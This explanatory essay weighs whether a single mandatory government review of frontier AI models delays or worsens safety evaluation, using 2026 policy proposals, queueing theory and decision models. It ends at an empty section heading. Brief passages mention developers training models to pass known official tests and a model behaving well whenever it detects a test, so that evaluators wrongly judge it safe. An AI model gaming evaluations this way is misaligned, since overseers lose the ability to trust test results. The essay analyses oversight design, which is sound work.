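# Do single mandatory review gateways slow or degrade the safety evaluation of AI systems?

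## What a single mandatory gateway is and what is in dispute

A review gateway is a review that a product must pass before its maker may deploy it. New medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear plant designs all go through one. For AI, the dispute in 2026 is mostly about whether one government body should test every frontier model, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, before release. Critics expect such a gateway to slow releases and perhaps make the testing worse. Supporters think the current mix of voluntary testing and improvised government intervention already produces bad decisions.

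### One submission, from filing to re-review

The American AI Security Act is an example of how a gateway might work. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill in the US Congress on 10 November 2026, but it is not law. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

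Suppose a developer submits a model for review on 1 March. Reviewers in other fields usually check first that a submission is complete and return it if it isn't. A reviewer of AI models would probably need a similar check to set the start date of the review period. If the testers are busy, the model then waits in the backlog of submissions received but not yet decided until, say, 21 March. The testers spend 18 days looking for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They then send the developer questions, the answers take a week, and the decision comes on 15 April.

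The total time from submission to decision is 45 days, but the review time, spent on the work itself, is only 18. Better testing tools would shorten the review time but would not directly reduce the 20 days in line, which depend on how many other models arrived and how fast the office clears them. The office's throughput is the number of reviews it completes in a given period. Its utilisation is the rate of submissions divided by the rate at which it can complete reviews, so an office that receives twelve models a year and could handle fifteen runs at 80%.

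The bill sets a review deadline of 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. In the example, the first 30 days run out on 31 March, ten days into testing. A missed deadline can lead to automatic clearance, automatic refusal or more time, depending on the rule. Gottheimer and Lawler chose to give the government more time first, then let the developer deploy if the review is still unfinished.

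When the NSA finishes a review, it issues recommendations, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying them out. The reviewer can err by clearing a system that it should have stopped or changed (a false approval) or by stopping or delaying one that was acceptable (a false rejection). A substantial modification to a model requires another review. Developers update their models often, so the definition of "substantial" may determine the workload as much as the number of new models does.

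### Single, mandatory and blocking

People in this debate often conflate three properties. A gateway is single if only one body can perform the review. It is mandatory if developers cannot lawfully bypass it. The reviewer has blocking power if it can stop a deployment, rather than only test and report. Actual proposals combine these properties in different ways.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law published in June, would require the most capable models to undergo a pre-release test at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would still decide whether to release. In a critical markup with the same title, Khan (2026) objects that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really running a gate. On Khan's reading,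 CAISI would become a well-funded red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) with a disclosure rule attached.

A voluntary review can also delay a release. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Commerce Secretary wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later". But a White House official said that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House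 is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

Even a mandatory audit can differ from a single gateway. OpenAI's blueprint would also require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with safety requirements, but each developer would pick its own auditor, and a yearly audit need not delay any particular launch. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an advocacy and research group, wants audits required for all frontier developers, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September 2026 that relies on internal and external auditors, and the White House has since set 31 December as the deadline for hiring the external ones, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI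 bills yet* (2026).

A legal mandate did not cause any delay in GPT-5.6's public release. Making the same review mandatory might lengthen such a delay, shorten it or have no effect. A statute could set a fixed deadline, which the informal process lacked.

### The case against a gateway

Critics commonly complain that a gateway delays deployment. After the GPT-5.6 request, David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, warned against departing from a strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation, and the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), which reported both remarks, described the underlying worry as a speed limit on American labs but not on their Chinese rivals. These are predictions from interested parties, not measurements. Other investors and executives in the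 article objected to unpredictability rather than to review itself, and asked for clear rules in place of case-by-case decisions.

A gateway might also delay the evaluation itself by making other testers wait. Something like this seems to have happened in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, relaying a report by Politico, adds that Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, explaining that only a set of US organisations had access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic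 had declined to submit a model. The displacement was partial, since UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

Losing a second evaluator reduces the quality of evaluation as well as slowing it, and critics expect quality to suffer in other ways too. An overloaded reviewer with a deadline will be tempted to rush. Khan argues that the requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would constrain developers least when CAISI is busiest, because a developer could release a model as soon as the deadline passed. Removing the deadline would protect the depth of the tests but lengthen the queue, so a remedy for either poor quality or delay can worsen the other.

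A single gateway can also make wrong decisions. If the only reviewer makes a mistake, there is no second reviewer to catch it. Developers could also train their models to pass a known set of official tests, a possibility the startup founder Siméon Campos raised with Axios. Political pressure is another source of error, since whoever controls the only reviewer controls every release.

### The case for one

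Defenders reply that a single body can pool expertise too scarce to spread around. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Khan argues that governments certify private assessors when there is too much work to do themselves, as the United States does for cloud security, but that roughly five frontier labs do not create that much work. A government team could also be quicker to set up than a private industry of assessors, and easier to keep independent. Khan accepts that the volume could grow as model versions multiply, and suggests that a hybrid might then make sense.

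A mandatory gateway can also force developers to hand over evidence they would otherwise withhold. Khan notes that under the transparency rules in OpenAI's blueprint, a lab would write its own safety framework, report on its own performance and decide what to redact. A reviewer with a right to see the model and the unredacted file could check whether the report leaves anything out. Developers would have to be compelled to give this access, but it does not obviously require a single reviewer or the power to block.

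The third argument is that auditors have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them, and a single public reviewer removes that choice. But this incentive depends on who selects and pays the auditors, not on how many there are. Khan mentions rotation and independent selection as standard fixes. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with computing resources and funding independent of the companies. This would allow several reviewers without letting developers choose the most lenient one. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organisation Fathom, goes further towards a market and calls for competing independent verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. It is unclear whether accountability after the fact would outweigh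 the incentive to please a paying client, and for catastrophic harms that accountability might come too late.

### Who holds what in 2026

The think tank Third Way has made one of the fuller arguments for mandatory testing. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) notes that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and argues that it should do the same for frontier models and block the release of any that fail. Under voluntary testing, a lab can withdraw at any time. Sexton's main example is the government directive of 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The directive came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. It was not based on a systematic evaluation. The government issued no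 such order for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similar in capability. When it later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, it did not explain what had changed.

Sexton argues that the White House already has a veto, so a mandatory gateway would not introduce one, and that a statute would make the veto's use more predictable. Under the statute, decisions to block would be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before the general public.

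Sexton leaves open who should do the vetting. CAISI could do it, with clear lines of authority and easier access to classified information. The alternative is independent verification organisations, private assessors that the government licenses and the labs pay. Sexton acknowledges that frontier models ship on a timescale of months while some agencies take years to act, and that giving the executive branch authority over releases invites political misuse. Private assessors might resist that pressure better, but badly designed rules would lead them to approve models without real scrutiny. Even an advocate of the design therefore accepts that delay and bad decisions are real risks.

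In *Kicking the Tires*, published in May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued for voluntary vetting. Their first objection to a mandate is that they found no statute that clearly lets the president compel vetting. The most likely candidate, the Defense Production Act of 1950, exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, and its information-gathering powers do not clearly cover forcing a lab to disclose a model. They propose instead that labs give CAISI any model with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would warn the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose director could, if the legal conditions were met, draw on an emergency fund to help local governments, companies and others protect themselves. The interval before release would therefore also give defenders time to prepare.

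Ball and Frazier argue that labs would agree to voluntary federal testing because no lab wants to be the one that skipped it before a wave of cyberattacks, and because cooperation is the most likely way to avoid a mandatory regime. The Fable 5 directive came five weeks after their article, under export controls, a route they had not discussed. It weakens the idea that a voluntary system leaves the release decision with the developer, but it does not refute their legal point, which was about compelled testing.

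OpenAI sits between these positions. It wants the CAISI test to be compulsory and time-limited, but it also wants developers to be free to use other evaluators before or alongside it, and calls for "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI is one of the companies CAISI would test. Ball thought the plan reasonable because he considers largely unclassified testing by a civilian agency less likely to become licensing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes that reaction in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, doubts that testing can be kept separate from the power to block a release. He thinks the government will act on a sufficiently alarming result whether or not the statute lets the tester block. Others would write the power to block into law. Anthropic has proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety in which the government can stop or reverse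 a deployment, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release.

### What would count as evidence

A review delays a release only if it pushes back the launch date. Suppose CAISI takes three weeks to review a model. If the developer submits it three weeks before the planned launch and uses that time for its own final checks, the launch date does not move. If the developer can submit only a finished product, the review delays the launch by the full three weeks. Measuring delay therefore requires estimating when the model would have been released without the review, and it should separate time spent waiting from time spent working.

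Decision quality is harder to observe. False approvals sometimes become visible when a cleared system does damage, although one bad outcome does not prove that the review was careless. False rejections are much harder to detect, because nobody sees how the stopped system would have behaved. A tally of visible failures therefore tends to make a lax reviewer look worse than a needlessly strict one.

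The answer also depends on what the gateway is compared with. Compared with no review, a gateway that takes any time is likely to delay something, and the question is whether the errors it prevents justify the delay. Comparing it with several reviewers working in parallel isolates the effect of having only one, provided that the two arrangements have similar powers and total resources. For the United States in 2026, the realistic alternative may be the improvised interventions Sexton describes, which also involved delays. Anthropic regained access for its customers only after weeks of negotiation.

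Critics and supporters both tend to skip the comparison with a better funded gateway. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million a year and wants at least $100 million. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts it at $10 million, about an eighth of what the British institute receives, and reports that the office, now called CAISSI, has no permanent head. Khan expects the scarcest resource to be expert staff, whom industry can pay far more, rather than computing power. Slow or shallow reviews from such an office would be weak evidence of what a single gateway can do with enough people.

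There is also little public record to examine. The office has stopped publishing its evaluations, and the White House had still not released its voluntary testing framework in September, a month after completing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without filing dates, decision dates and findings, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay comes from a slow review or a late submission.

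## What queueing theory predicts about waiting

Queueing theory is the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines. Outsiders can use it to calculate a gateway's average total time without filing and decision dates, if the gateway publishes two simpler figures. The theory also predicts that total time rises as a reviewer gets busier, and that the rise near full capacity is much steeper than most people would guess.

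A hypothetical gateway handles one review at a time and takes about 18 days for each, so it can complete 20 a year. Developers send it 16 submissions a year.

### Little's law

Let L be the average backlog, λ (lambda) the number of submissions that arrive per year, and W the average total time in years. Little's law is then

L = λW

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose the year begins and ends with no backlog, and the 16 submissions spend an average of three months each at the office, for a total of 48 submission-months. Dividing that total by the 12 months of the year gives an average backlog of 4, and dividing it by the 16 submissions gives the average time of 3 months. Because both averages come from the same total, the average backlog equals the arrival rate times the average time: 16 per year × 0.25 years = 4.

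The law holds exactly for any observed period, however erratic the arrivals and in whatever order the office handles the files. Files already pending when the period starts count as arrivals, and only the time they spend inside the period counts. If a gateway published its yearly submissions and average backlog, it would therefore reveal its average total time without disclosing anything about a particular model.

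Little stresses that the law is a tool for measurement, not forecasting. If two more submissions arrive next year, the backlog and the total time will both change, and L = λW alone cannot determine either. Forecasting them also requires an account of why files wait.

### Why a nearly full reviewer is slow

The simplest model has one reviewer who takes submissions in order of arrival. Submissions arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) a year. The reviewer has the capacity to complete an average of μ (mu) reviews a year, so the average review takes 1/μ years. Review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The model also assumes that how long a review has already taken does not help predict how much longer it will last.

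A new submission then finds L files ahead of it on average, including the one on the reviewer's desk. Each takes 1/μ years, and so does the new file itself, which gives W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW and rearranging produces

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The average total time depends only on the gap between capacity and arrivals. In the example μ is 20.

| Submissions a year | Utilisation | Average total time | Part spent waiting | Average backlog |
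| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 80% | 3 months | 73 days | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 6 months | 164 days | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 12 months | 347 days | 19 |

A nineteenth submission adds six months to the average wait, although each review still takes 18 days. A queue forms even when the office can handle more submissions than it receives, because it cannot save idle time for later. If nothing arrives for two months, the office loses the capacity for about three reviews and cannot get it back when four models arrive together. The less spare capacity it has, the longer it takes to clear the resulting backlog.

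With 20 submissions or more, there is no stable average wait and the backlog grows without limit. *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a set of lecture notes from the Israeli university Technion, proves that the same threshold applies to far more general one-server queues, where waiting times stay finite in the long run only if utilisation is below 100%.

This steepness also means that a small increase in capacity can greatly reduce delays. With 18 submissions a year, raising the office's capacity from 20 reviews a year to 22 would cut the average total time from six months to three. A gateway with a long backlog may therefore be only slightly understaffed, and its delays would be poor evidence that gateways are inherently slow.

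Total times also vary widely around the average. In this model, when the average is three months, about one submission in seven takes more than six months and one in twenty takes more than nine. Just over half are still undecided after 60 days, the longest review period in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill.

### Uneven arrivals and uneven reviews

Real submissions and reviews can be more or less regular than the simple model assumes. For a single reviewer with arbitrary patterns, most measures of performance have no simple exact formula, as *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with 1/(1-ρ) scaling* (2017) notes. The usual substitute is an approximation that goes back to the mathematician John Kingman's work in the early 1960s:

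Wq ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (ca² + cs²)/2 × τ

Here Wq is the average wait before a review begins, ρ (rho) is utilisation and τ (tau) is the average review time. The average total time is Wq plus τ. The symbol ca measures how irregular the arrivals are, and is the standard deviation of the gaps between submissions divided by the average gap, while cs is the same measure for review times.

At 80% utilisation the first factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The simple model sets ca and cs to 1, so the wait is 4 × 1 × 18 = 72 days, or about 73 in the table, which uses the unrounded review time. If submissions arrived at perfectly even intervals and every review took exactly 18 days, both measures of irregularity would be zero and nobody would wait.

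If nine reviews in ten take 10 days and the tenth takes 93, the average is still about 18 days, but cs² rises to about 1.85 and the average wait to 104 days. If submissions also come in bunches, so that ca² is 3, the wait reaches about 177 days. Total time then more than doubles, to over six months, even though the number of submissions and the average workload haven't changed.

This matters for plans to speed up a gateway with better tools. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that switches from manual work to checking drafts made by AI. Manual tasks take an hour on average and vary little (a squared coefficient of variation of 0.10). Tasks with AI help average 0.85 hours but vary much more (1.25), because a few errors get past the check and need long repairs later. When tasks arrive at half the rate the manual team could handle, their formula gives a longer average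 wait with AI (about 0.71 hours) than with manual work (about 0.55 hours). Once arrivals pass about 76% of manual capacity, the wait is shorter with AI, because near saturation the saving in average task time matters more than the added variability.

The result is purely theoretical, and Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters for illustration, but it suggests that a gateway should report the spread of its review times as well as the average. An automated test suite that handled routine models in a day could still leave developers waiting if difficult models took longer than before.

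According to the Technion notes, Kingman's approximation becomes more accurate as utilisation approaches 100%. It is less reliable for an office with low utilisation, where waits are short anyway.

### Returned files

So far each submission has needed only one review. Suppose instead that one review in five ends with the developer changing the model and resubmitting it. The 16 original submissions would use only four-fifths of the office's capacity, but they lead to 3.2 resubmissions, those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, for a total of 16/(1 − 0.2) = 20 reviews a year. That is the office's whole capacity, so the backlog grows without limit.

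Returns lengthen delays well before that point. If a share p of reviews ends in resubmission, the office finishes only μ(1 − p) submissions a year, and a submission spends an average of 1/(μ(1 − p) − λ) years there over all its passes. With one return in ten, that is 1/(18 − 16), or six months, double the time without returns. This excludes the weeks the developer spends fixing the model.

These figures assume that a second review takes as long as the first, but checking a single fix should be quicker. If second reviews took half as long, then at a return rate of one in five, repeat work would take as much time as two full reviews instead of four, and utilisation would be 90%. The backlog would be long but finite. Requiring a complete retest after every change would eliminate that saving.

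Work can return to a review team because a reviewer caught a fault or because a reviewer missed one. Bartolucci and Vivo focus on missed faults, which come back later as extra work for the same team. In their model, a congested team also checks less, which affects both accuracy and delay. If reviewers at a gateway rushed through a backlog, some of the same AI models could return after release as urgent cases.

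### One shared queue or several

Pooling is the best argument from queueing theory for a single gateway. If two separate offices can each complete 10 reviews a year and each receive 8 submissions, the average time for waiting and review at each is 1/(10 − 8) years, or six months. If the offices merge their waiting lists and whichever is free takes the next file, the average falls to about 3.3 months.

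With separate lists, about a quarter of the time one office sits idle while a file waits at the other. A shared list prevents this, although nobody works any faster after the merger.

If the two staffs worked together on every file and finished each in half the time, the average would fall to 3 months. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from the shared list. Several independent testers could also share a list if a common intake desk assigned each model to whichever tester was free. Developers could get part of the gain themselves by choosing the shorter line, provided they could see both. Queueing theory therefore favours pooling submissions, which doesn't require a single reviewing body.

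In practice, shared queues do not always outperform separate ones. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) studied the emergency department of a 162-bed hospital in northern California that stopped using a shared queue in August 2008. Before the change, patients waited in a common pool until a bed came free, when a nurse placed the next patient in it and assigned a physician in strict rotation. Afterwards, the nurse assigned a physician as soon as the patient arrived, still in rotation. Each physician now managed six beds and two hallway trolleys, and could see on a screen which patients in the waiting room were theirs.

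The analysis covered 231,081 patients between March 2007 and July 2010. A separate area for less serious cases kept its old procedure and served as the comparison. Song and colleagues measured how the gap between the two areas changed, so anything affecting both equally would cancel out. The version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* published in 2015 estimates that separate queues shortened stays by 17% and waits by 9%. For an average patient of medium severity, the stay was 39 minutes shorter, and only four of those minutes came from the wait.

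Most of the saving therefore came during treatment, whose length the simple formulas treat as fixed. According to the published version, physicians took more ownership of their patients and beds. In the shared system, a physician who discharged someone quickly freed a bed that might go to a colleague's patient. With their own beds and patient list, physicians had a reason to chase up test results and move patients through treatment. They earned a flat rate per shift, so money did not drive the change.

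Song and colleagues also looked for signs of worse care. In the 2013 draft, they found no significant change in X-ray use or hospital admissions, and deaths in the department fell. These checks are fairly coarse, and the data did not include clinical outcomes after discharge.

The study is also limited to one hospital and one change. Treatment times rose in the comparison area after the switch, which would exaggerate the main area's improvement, although a simple before-and-after comparison of the main area also showed shorter stays. More importantly for the theory, the old system was not quite the shared queue that the formulas describe. The nurse assigned physicians in rotation regardless of how busy they were, so a patient could go to an overloaded physician while another had time. This meant the hospital had already lost part of the benefit of pooling before the study began.

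The finding is more relevant to how an AI gateway is organised internally than to how many gateways there should be. A single office could keep one intake list and assign each submission to a named team that stays responsible for it until the decision. Giving the team control of the computing time and specialist staff it needs would probably also help, since the physicians got their own beds along with their own patients.

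### How frontier AI departs from the formulas

No public dataset times enough frontier-model reviews to test these predictions. What follows is reasoning about where the formulas would mislead.

Frontier submissions are few. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs, and if each had no more than one model under review, the backlog could never exceed five. The last in line would get its decision after about 90 days if each review took the average 18 days. The 19-file backlog in the table could not happen under these conditions. It would become possible if the rules also covered updates, since a lab could then have several files pending at once.

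A slow gateway can still cause delay despite this limit. A lab might hold back its next model until the office had cleared the last one, or bundle several changes into one submission. The queue would then look short, and the delay would not appear in any statistic. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that their model leaves out this effect of long waits on demand.

Small numbers also make long-run averages a poor guide to any particular year. An office that opened with an empty queue and received 16 submissions a year would get close to its three-month average wait within a few years. At 19 a year, it would take decades to get close to its twelve-month average, because such a large backlog builds up only through long runs of bad luck. A new gateway could therefore run at a dangerously high utilisation for some time before long waits appeared.

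Clustered submissions, by contrast, make the average time longer than the simple formula predicts. Labs compete, so a launch by one gives the others a reason to hurry. Suppose the office receives only 10 submissions a year, in two groups of five, each group arriving on a single day. Utilisation would be 50%, and the formula would predict an average total time of 37 days. The actual average would be 55 days, and the last model in each group would take 91 days, even if the reviewers had been idle for months beforehand.

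Reviews also vary widely in length. A new model with unfamiliar capabilities might take months to test, and a minor update a few days. If the office reviews models in order of arrival, the update can wait behind the new model for far longer than its own review takes. Taking short reviews first would lower the average wait but delay the models that probably matter most for safety.

Developers choose when to submit, whereas the simple model assumes that submissions arrive at random. If labs booked review slots in advance, arrivals would be more regular, which would reduce ca in Kingman's formula. But if a place in line is valuable, a lab has a reason to file early with an unfinished model and swap in the finished one later, which would increase the number of returned files.

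A review that overlaps with development need not delay the launch, but it has to be both quick and predictable so that the developer knows how early to file. If review times vary as much as they do in the simple model, a lab facing a three-month average would need to file nine months ahead to be 95% sure of a decision in time, and there may be no AI system to test that early.

### Submissions produced with AI

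All of these calculations assume that the number of submissions stays steady. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that where people can use AI to produce submissions, the work of reviewing them will outgrow the capacity of human reviewers. Naito defines supervisory load as the number of submissions multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs. If load grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, load will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there is at the start.

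At 30% annual growth, the gateway with 16 submissions and room for 20 would reach capacity in about ten months. Doubling the staff would add another 2.6 years. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95% cut in load would delay the problem by only 11.4 years at that growth rate. Slowing the growth does more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

Naito offers some evidence that surges of this kind have begun. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the jump to drafting with AI. Researchers who adopted language models raised their output of preprints (papers released before peer review) by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Naito also cites a study of more than 200,000 European patent applications, in which those filed when the office had a heavier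 workload took longer to examine. This is consistent with queueing theory, but the study does not test the theory's formulas.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar strain on reviewers at a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 22% longer from first edit to completion than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. The labelled changes may also have been harder, so the comparison does not prove that AI caused the delay. The company coped mainly by letting more changes skip human review. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review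 rose from about 19% to 84%. The study found no sudden rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed.

Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review without judging its content. An office would score each submission by things it can count, such as pages or claims, and cap the hours its reviewers spend each week. For anyone to exceed the normal allowance, a verified person would have to spend time waiting. The cap protects reviewers from overload but does not shorten the queue. By Little's law, delays grow with the backlog when throughput is fixed, so the office must also limit what it admits. In Naito's simulation, which uses assumed parameter ranges, the scheme delays overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone.

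The argument fits a frontier-model gateway rather badly. Naito restricts it to fields where anyone can submit, but only a handful of labs can train a frontier model, and they cannot multiply their submissions at almost no cost. The argument would fit much better if the gateway also covered applications built on those models, or every modified version of them. Review time per model could still grow, because each new capability adds something to test and AI makes it easy to write very long safety files.

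Capacity may also be able to grow by more than fixed steps, because AI can be used for reviewing as well as writing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review in its main track. Those reviews supplemented at least two human ones per paper, so they did not reduce the human reviewers' work. Naito objects to relying on such tools, arguing that where a person is accountable for the decision, someone must check the automated checker too. But under Naito's own mathematics, load never overtakes capacity if capacity grows by at least the same percentage. An AI gateway could achieve that growth if automated tests did most of the reviewing and staff had to examine only a small, stable share of the results.

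## What theory predicts about the quality of decisions

A gateway can keep its queue short and still make bad decisions. Its error rate depends on how accurate each reviewer is, how many reviewers there are, and whose approval counts. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assumed that individuals sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones, and compared two ways of combining their judgements. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one unit can accept it.

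### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each clear 10% of unsafe systems and stop 10% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent.

If two reviewers each err 10% of the time, independently of each other, and both must approve a system, an unsafe system is approved only when both err, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A safe system needs two correct judgements, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so 19% of safe systems are rejected. If either reviewer can approve alone, 19% of unsafe systems are approved and 1% of safe systems are rejected.

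A single reviewer's error rates are always halfway between those of a pair who must both approve and a pair in which either can approve. If second reviews took no extra time or money, one reviewer would never do better than the better pair. Which pair is better depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much harm each type of error does. If 10 in 100 submissions are unsafe, requiring both approvals prevents an average of 0.9 false approvals and adds 8.1 false rejections compared with one reviewer. That is worthwhile if a false approval does more than nine times the harm of a false rejection. Below that ratio, letting either reviewer approve is better. The ratio could easily exceed nine for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, and be well below nine for a minor update.

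In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees of different sizes that require different levels of consensus. If three reviewers vote and the majority decides, both error rates fall from 10% to 2.8%. But three reviews cost three times as much as one. If an office had to split one review's budget three ways, and this raised each reviewer's error rate to 20%, the majority would be wrong 10.4% of the time, slightly more often than a single reviewer with the full budget.

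### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These gains depend on the reviewers' independence. Suppose that in half of all cases something they have in common leads them to the same answer, and in the other half they judge independently. The chance that both clear an unsafe system is then half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%.

| Who must approve | False approvals / false rejections, independent errors | The same, with half of judgements shared |
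| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Both of two | 1% / 19% | 5.5% / 14.5% |
| Either of two | 19% / 1% | 14.5% / 5.5% |
| Two of three | 2.8% / 2.8% | 6.4% / 6.4% |

AI evaluators probably share many methods and much of their information, since they may use the same public benchmarks and rely on the same documents from the developer. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, they could all wrongly conclude that it is safe. A second reviewer is more useful if it uses different methods or has a kind of access to the model that the first reviewer lacked.

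A single gateway could also make developers' own testing more alike. Macey (2017) argues that uniform banking regulation led large banks to analyse risk in the same way and so to make the same errors at the same time. If frontier labs concentrated on passing one official set of tests, they might drop other tests that would have found different problems.

Whether several reviewers are safer than one therefore depends on how their decisions are combined. If the United States and Britain could each block a worldwide release, there would be fewer false approvals and more false rejections. A market of private assessors would have the opposite effect if a developer needed only one certificate. With five independent assessors of the accuracy assumed above, an unsafe model has a 41% chance of being approved by at least one. Making the first refusal binding would remove that problem. A single office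 could also require two of its own teams to approve, although their shared management and tools would make them more likely to make the same errors.

A single gateway also makes the quality of reviews depend heavily on who runs it. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of appointed managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised. Their model concerns appointments, but the reasoning carries over fairly well to gateways. An excellent head would improve every review, but no other gateway would limit the damage done by a poor one.

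### How a queue changes the best decision

So far, each reviewer's accuracy has been treated as fixed. In practice it depends on how long the reviewer spends on a file, and the waiting-time formulas show that longer reviews delay everyone later in the queue.

Anand, Pac and Veeraraghavan (2011), in *Quality–Speed Conundrum*, model services that improve as the provider spends more time with each customer. Customers weigh quality against price and delay, and the provider chooses how fast to work. Surprisingly, as more providers compete, prices rise and each provider works more slowly. Competition among private AI assessors would therefore not necessarily produce hasty reviews. However, the model assumes that customers want quality, and an AI developer mainly wants clearance.

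*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) examines when a reviewer should stop testing. In the model, people arrive over time and the reviewer runs a series of imperfect tests on each, updating the estimated chance that the person is of a given type. The best policy is to keep testing while that estimate stays within a range, and under some further conditions the range narrows as the queue grows.

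A simplified example shows how a longer queue can justify less testing. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, and that clearing an unsafe model or blocking a safe one causes a loss of 100 units. Clearing the model now has an expected loss of 30. One more test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, would reduce this to 20. The test would also delay the model under review and every file behind it, at a loss of 2 units each. With four files in total, the delay causes a loss of 8, which is less than the 10 the test saves, so the reviewer should run the test. With six, the loss from delay is 12, so the reviewer should clear the model immediately.

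| Files held up by one more test | Chance of being unsafe at which the test is worthwhile |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 22% to 78% |
| 5 | 30% to 70% |
| 10 | 40% to 60% |
| 15 | None |

When the queue is long, the reviewer should keep testing only the most uncertain cases and decide the rest on what is already known. Sometimes this means deciding against a test result, as Alizamir and colleagues also find in their full model. Suppose a routine first test flags an AI system that had only a 10% chance of being unsafe, raising the estimate to 31%. Another test is just worth running if it would delay five cases, but if it would delay ten, the reviewer should clear the system despite the flag from its only test.

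Whether a rushed reviewer will be lenient, as critics of deadlines tend to assume, depends on the losses from each kind of error. If a false approval causes a loss of 900 units instead of 100, a reviewer with no time to test should stop any model with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. Congestion would then cause many hasty refusals. Testing would also remain worthwhile for longer, in some cases until one more test delayed 27 files. With only about five frontier labs, a gateway should therefore rarely need to cut a serious investigation short, unless each week of delay causes a very large loss.

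People do not follow these rules well. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants stopped testing too soon when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Their accuracy was lower and their congestion costs were higher than under the best policy. A written rule that links the depth of testing to the backlog might therefore improve a reviewer's accuracy without slowing reviews.

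More staff may not shorten the queue, either. In *Design and Analysis of Diagnostic Service Centers*, Wang, Debo and colleagues (2010) model medical advice services and find that adding capacity can increase congestion when accuracy matters as well as speed. This could happen at an AI gateway, for example, if reviewers used the extra time to test more thoroughly. A larger budget might then improve decisions without shortening waits, and the money would look wasted to anyone who measured only delay.

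### What the reviewer gets blamed for

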